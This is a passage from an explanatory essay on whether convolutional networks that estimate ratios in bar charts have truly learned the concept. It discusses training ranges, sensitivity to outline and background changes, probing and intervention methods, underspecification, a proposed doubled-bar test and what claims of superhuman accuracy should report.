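Funke and colleagues are more cautious about their network for telling closed outlines from open ones. They tested it on 15 new versions of the task. It still worked on curved outlines, outlines with more edges than any in training, and images without surrounding lines, but its accuracy was close to chance when the lines changed colour or width. They think it solves the task differently from people, but add that it is "equally difficult to prove that the model does not understand the concept". However, they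 also write in a figure caption that the network did not learn the concept. Their caution makes sense, because a rule that works for new shapes but fails for new colours doesn't fit well with either conclusion, that the network learned the concept or that it didn't.

### Every instrument has a range

A judge of ratios can be competent without handling every legible pair of bars, just as a kitchen scale that stops at five kilograms still measures weight. People also did worse on very short and very long bars, and nobody concludes that they never learned what a ratio is.

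But the scale's limit comes from how it is built, whereas VGG19's came from its training data, since the same architecture handled tall bars after training on them. A child learning multiplication is a closer comparison. A child who can do 7 × 8 but not 13 × 14 may have memorised a table that stops at 12 × 12, or she may know the method but lose track of the digits in her head. Pencil and paper would help her only if she knows the method.

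This is the distinction between competence and performance that Firestone applied to machines, and it goes back to Noam Chomsky's work on language. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophy paper about language models, argues that a system may still have a capacity it failed to show if something else explains the failure better. For example, a language model that receives the word "strawberry" as three chunks of text may miscount the letters because it has no direct access to them. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* gives the extreme case of people who still have the ability to read when something blocks their view of the page.

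A child can fail a test because she misunderstands the wording of a question, and a language model can fail because of the format of the prompt, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Most explanations of this kind don't apply to a chart-reading CNN, because it receives no instructions, has only one output, and was trained only to make that output equal the ratio.

Some very short bars cover so few pixels that they are barely legible, which explains part of the error on values below 10. Poor legibility cannot explain the errors on bars 80 pixels tall, which are the easiest to measure. Alternatively, the network might encode the lengths correctly and make mistakes only when converting them into an answer. Testing this requires examining the network's internal activations.

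According to *Just aware enough* (2026), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin define a model's capability as something it would reliably succeed at under appropriate conditions when it "tries". The success must also not be a coincidence, which rules out memorised answers. A CNN trained only to estimate ratios can be said to try on every chart, so whether it has the capability depends on which conditions count as appropriate.

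Which charts a network should have to read correctly before we say it has learned the quantity depends on the use. If only charts from the training program count, no test on other charts could show that the network lacks the capability, but hardly any instrument would have the capability if it had to work on every legible chart. Someone who wants to extract ratios from published charts needs a network that handles the bar heights and styles found in them, so errors on tall bars count against a network trained on short ones. Those errors would not matter in a program that only draws short bars.

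### A thicker outline is not a matter of range

Cui and colleagues found errors of about 16 percentage points on one type of chart when they made the bars' outlines one pixel thicker. A limited range cannot explain these errors, because the bars' values and their ratios were both familiar.

Treating a new outline width as outside the training range would reduce the claim that the network has learned ratios to the claim that it is accurate on charts from one program, which nobody disputes. If every training chart had the same outline width, that range contains only one value. The same would be true of bar width, the position of the dots and everything else that was constant in training, so a change in any of them would also count as outside the range.

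Measuring a quantity also means not responding to other things. If painting a scale grey changed its readings by a sixth of their full range, something other than weight would be affecting them, and nobody would call the problem a narrow range.

Instruments have operating conditions as well as ranges. A kitchen scale may give wrong readings in a freezer and still be a scale, and a defender of the networks could argue that they are similar. But people rarely weigh food in a freezer, and the manufacturer can state the permitted temperatures. Slightly thicker outlines are ordinary in charts, and nobody could have listed the networks' operating conditions in advance. The researchers learned only by testing that moving the title was mostly harmless and that darkening the background was not.

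A narrower argument therefore works better. A person or network that has learned to judge ratios gives nearly the same answer when only the outline or background changes and the bars stay legible. The networks in this study did not, so what they learned depended on the outline and background as well as the ratio.

This conclusion applies to particular trained networks, since others of the same kind could handle altered charts after training on them. There is no direct evidence that it applies to the VGG19 networks in the sampling experiments, because nobody tested those on altered charts. They would probably do poorly too, since they were trained on a single drawing style.

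### Could the lengths be right and the answer wrong?

A wrong answer does not show at which step the network went wrong. In the sampling experiments, VGG19's convolutional layers process the chart, a further layer reduces the result to 256 numbers, and the output is a weighted sum of those numbers:

estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₂₅₆z₂₅₆ + b

Even if the convolutional layers measured both bars perfectly, the last layers would still have to divide one length by the other, which they can only approximate with a piecewise linear function. For bars of 40 and 45 pixels, the ratio is 89%, and each extra pixel on the taller bar lowers it by about two percentage points. If the last layers kept that slope until the taller bar reached 80 pixels, they would output about 20% instead of 50%. Such a network would have learned length but would divide accurately only within its training range.

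Researchers can look for bar heights inside the network with a probe. They freeze the network, record its internal values for many charts and fit a simple formula, usually another weighted sum, that predicts a bar's height from those values. If the formula also works on charts not used to fit it, the height can be recovered from the network's internal values.

*RepProbe* (2026) found this kind of split in models that count repeated actions in videos. A probe on the final layer recovered the count far more accurately than the models reported it. The probe and the models' own output step are both linear formulas applied to the same values, so the probe was no more complex, and the paper attributes the errors to the output step. The models also tended to give a number more often if it is common in text (a correlation of 0.41).

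*Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) reports a similar result for continuous measurements. A probe with about 6,000 adjustable numbers estimated the pose of a hand with an average error of 6.1 degrees, while the model's text answers were much less accurate. Light further training of the model removed part of the difference.

The fault can also lie in the network's internal values. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) probed a pretrained vision network for physical quantities and found much larger errors at high intensities. More complex probes did not remove the problem, which suggests that the internal values did not distinguish the intense cases well. This is closer to a range shift than the counting example is, because the errors were concentrated at the high end of the scale.

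None of the bar-chart studies discussed here used probes. A researcher who tried it would have to decide which charts to use for fitting the probe. Suppose the network had trained on marked bars of up to 45 pixels:

- Fitting the probe on bars of all heights would test only whether tall bars leave some trace in the internal values. Even a network with random weights might pass.
- Fitting it on bars of up to 45 pixels and testing it on taller ones would show whether the network's code for length continues past the training range. If it did, the fault would lie in the later steps.

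A failed probe would be harder to interpret. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) notes that a probe can fail on values averaged over the whole image even when the separate values for each part contain the information.

Schott and colleagues have some indirect evidence that the fault lies in the representation. Their small readout network, which received the true settings as numbers, could extrapolate even after the researchers flipped the signs. If their image-processing layers had output the settings in this form, the readout could have continued past the training range. But they did not test nonlinear distortions of the settings, and their readout only had to copy numbers, whereas a bar-chart network also has to divide.

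### Recoverable is not the same as used

A probe needs a baseline. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, used three: always guessing the most common answer, probes fitted to shuffled answers, and probes on an untrained network.

*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) adds another check: correct the model's output for systematic bias before comparing it with the probe. If that closes the gap, the gap is no evidence of a deeper failure. For example, if a network's estimates rose at only 60% of the right rate above 0.52, a user could correct them with

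corrected ratio = 0.52 + (estimate − 0.52) / 0.6

An estimate of 0.75 would become 0.90. The network's output would already have contained the information, but on the wrong scale. However, someone would need charts with high ratios to find the 0.6, and dividing by it would make random errors two-thirds larger.

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that a model's internal values contain the information, not that the model uses it. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) therefore combined probes with interventions, which replace some of these values with those from another image, called the donor. Donors with a different answer moved the model's scores towards that answer more often than control donors did, at least in the early and middle layers.

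A similar test for bar charts could start with a chart whose marked bars are 20 and 40 pixels tall, so the correct answer is 50%. The marked bars in the donor chart would be 20 and 32 pixels tall, which makes its answer 62.5%. The researcher would copy from the donor only the part of the network's internal values that encodes the taller bar's height. If the network uses that part, its answer should rise from about 50% to about 62.5%. Copying the same part from a chart that differs from the first only in its unmarked bars should leave the answer unchanged.

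Niu and colleagues designed charts for this kind of intervention on vision-language models. Each set of four charts combines two heights of the target bar with two axis scales, so a donor chart can differ from the original in only the bar height or only the scale.

Such tests can be inconclusive. In one of Tsiokos's experiments, the swap did not reliably change one quantity without changing the others, so it could not show whether the network used that quantity. Tsiokos treats this as a limit of the test, not as evidence that the network ignored the quantity.

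Tsiokos's experiments also show why "knowing" a quantity can mean several things. Small networks were trained to predict the next board in a game where only one of five sums mattered. A probe then recovered that sum 97% to 98% of the time and the other four 5% to 10% of the time. The networks' average error was tiny, but on some specially constructed sequences their predicted probabilities were off by about 0.25.

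Supplying the exact sums as extra inputs did not always prevent errors. Networks misread between 0 and 2 boards when each possible sum had its own on-off input, but between 10 and 317 when the same sums were given as ordinary numbers. Correct lengths inside a bar-chart network might likewise help little if they reached the last layers in a form that was hard to use.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) sets a demanding standard for saying that a network represents something. Researchers would have to identify the parts that carry the information, show what those parts cause inside the network, and explain how they contribute to its successes and failures. By this standard, a network trained on short bars could be said to represent length only if the same internal code explained both its accuracy on short bars and its errors on tall ones.

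Whether the network has learned the quantity matters mostly for how to fix it, since a user gets the wrong ratio either way. If the network still represents the bar lengths accurately, retraining only the last layers on a modest number of charts with tall bars might be enough.

### Could the network have learned ratios from those charts?

A network's failure to learn something is less of a flaw if the training data did not contain it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They distinguish this from cases where doing well in training conflicts with doing well in use. In an earlier study by another team, for example, a network that diagnosed skin lesions relied on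 the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training images, so a network that ignored them would have scored worse.

The bar charts contain no such conflict, because true division would have had no error on them, but they did not rule out other rules. If the network has not learned the ratio, the training data is therefore part of the reason, and the failure does not show that a CNN cannot learn ratios.

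D'Amour and colleagues show that a held-out score can be little help in choosing among the alternatives. They built 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic data, each using a different selection of closely related genetic variants. All were about equally accurate on new people from the mostly British training population, but their accuracy varied much more on people from outside it. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135, so a model's rank on the first group barely predicted its rank on the second.

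If chance decides which rule a network learns, networks that differ only in their random starting point should fail in different ways. But Schott and colleagues found that their models made similar mistakes even when their architectures differed. This is compatible with the data fitting more than one rule, since common training methods can still lead networks to similar wrong rules.

A user could train twenty copies of a chart-reading network and treat disagreement between them as a warning that a chart is unfamiliar, but this would give no warning if all twenty made the same mistake.

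### Four claims inside one word

Much of the disagreement comes from using "learned" for claims that need different evidence. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stating what a model should do as a "contract", a specific expectation that a test can show to be false. For ratio estimation there are at least four, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Claim about the network | Evidence needed | What the bar-chart studies found |
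|---|---|---|
| It is accurate on the sampled distribution | New charts from the program that drew the training charts | Supported by both large studies from 2025 |
| It is accurate between sampled values | Ratios and heights left out of training but lying between those included | Supported for ratios when training covers the scale well, but not with only three ratio bins |
| Changes that leave the ratio alone do not affect it | Pairs of charts that differ only in such a change | False for outlines, bar widths and backgrounds, mostly true for titles |
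| It is correct beyond the sampled range | Ratios or heights above the highest or below the lowest in training | False for both ratios and heights |

A system can handle changes in appearance without being accurate beyond the range of values it was trained on, and vice versa. A pixel-counting program written for one drawing style can measure bars of any height, but it may fail if the bars have a new outline. A network trained on short bars in hundreds of styles could handle the new outline but fail on taller bars.

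Average error can also hide changes in a network's answers. Suppose a network overestimates a ratio by five points on the original chart and underestimates it by five points after the background changes. Its absolute error is the same on both charts, although its answer moved by ten points. D'Amour and colleagues recommend what they call contrastive evaluations, which would reveal the shift because they compare the answers to matched inputs one pair at a time.

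A network that is accurate between sampled values is useful for a known set of charts. But it seems reasonable to say that it has learned ratios only if its answers stay the same when irrelevant properties change. Otherwise its answers depend on those properties as well as on the ratio.

### A test with doubled bars

Doubling the height of both marked bars leaves their ratio unchanged. Anyone with a trained network and the program that draws its charts can use this to test whether the network's answers depend only on the ratio or also on the size of the bars.

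Suppose the network trained on charts in which the taller marked bar was at most 45 pixels high. The test has four steps:

1. Choose pairs in which the taller bar is between 23 and 42 pixels high. After doubling, it will be between 46 and 84 pixels high, which is outside the training range but still fits in an image of 100 pixels.
2. Draw each pair and its doubled version with the same colours, line widths, positions and unmarked bars. Grouped charts are easiest. In the sampling experiments the dot in these charts sits three pixels above the base of the bar, so it doesn't have to move.
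3. Repeat each pair with many different sets of unmarked bars and average the answers, so that a single odd chart has little influence.
4. Calculate the average change in the answer, along with the usual error for the original and doubled charts.

With h for the shorter bar, H for the taller one and f for the network's answer, the average change is

S = (1/n) × Σ |f(2h, 2H) − f(h, H)|

Whole-number heights stay whole when doubled, so rounding does not alter the ratio. A second set of pairs, with taller bars of 10 to 22 pixels, is a control because doubling keeps them inside the training range. If the network's answers also change on these pairs, leaving the range cannot fully explain the changes. Some change is likely even for a good network, because errors are larger on short bars.

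The table shows the answers that different rules would produce for bars of 12 and 40 pixels, and for the same bars after doubling. The right answer is 30% both times.

| Rule | 12 and 40 pixels | 24 and 80 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the shorter bar by the taller | 30% | 30% |
| Divide, but never answer more than 52% | 30% | 30% |
| Always answer 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Treat every bar above 45 pixels as 45 pixels high | 30% | 53% |
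| Continue in a straight line from bars of 24 and 45 pixels | 30% | 12% |

To pass, the network must give answers that are correct as well as constant, because always answering 50% would also be constant. If its answers stay constant and correct on the doubled charts, it is not relying on a stored list of familiar heights, since it never trained on the heights of the taller bars in those charts. This would be evidence that the network is correct beyond the sampled range, but only for height.

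The capped rule would also pass this example, since it goes wrong only for high ratios. It would fail for bars of 36 and 40 pixels, giving 52% before and after doubling, when the right answer is 90%.

If the network fails, the direction in which its answer changes may suggest why. An answer of 53% would suggest that the network did not detect the taller bar's extra height, while 12% would suggest that it did but divided incorrectly. A probe for the taller bar's height could then check whether the network had detected it. Either failure would show that the network's answer depends on the size of the bars as well as their ratio, but not that it had learned nothing about length.

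The published errors suggest how much some networks' answers would change when the bars are doubled. VGG19 networks trained on the lowest heights missed by 2.5 points inside their training range and by about 9.3 points above it. If the original charts are typical of the first group and the doubled charts of the second, the answers must change by at least nearly 7 points on average, the difference between the two errors. Networks trained on heights from the whole scale with coverage sampling missed by about 1.5 points on average, so their answers should change by at most about 3 points on average. That would be close to a pass, but every doubled bar would lie inside their training range.

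### What a claim of "superhuman" accuracy should state

*A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* recommends publishing a model card, a short document that describes how a model was trained and tested. For a chart-reading network, it should explain how the researchers chose the training values, and give their range and distribution, the number of distinct values and the size of the images. A claim that a network is more accurate than people needs at least four pieces of information:

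- The range of values, for bar heights as well as for ratios.
- The number of distinct values, alongside the number of images.
- Whether the researchers split the data by image, by ratio or by height. A split by image can put the same pair of heights in both training and test.
- The error case by case, plotted against both ratio and height, with the edges of the training range marked.

The claim should also specify which properties of the drawings stayed constant, since changing any of them could affect the network's performance. Results from several training runs would show whether chance affected the outcome.

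The human score needs similar detail, including whether people judged the same charts as the network and how many each person judged. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that people, unlike algorithms, get tired when they repeat a task many times.

A complete claim about the VGG19 networks trained on randomly chosen ratios could read as follows. The networks trained on 60,000 black-and-white charts in one style, with marked bars 5 to 85 pixels high and ratios from 28 bins scattered between 0.06 and 0.99. On 19 ratio bins missing from training, their estimates were off by 1.1 percentage points on average. People's estimates were off by 5.6 points, probably on different charts. Nobody tested the networks on other styles.

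For the networks trained on the lowest heights, the claim should include separate errors for bars inside and outside the training range, instead of the average error, which roughly matched people's. A user could then rely on the network for short bars and measure the tall ones some other way.
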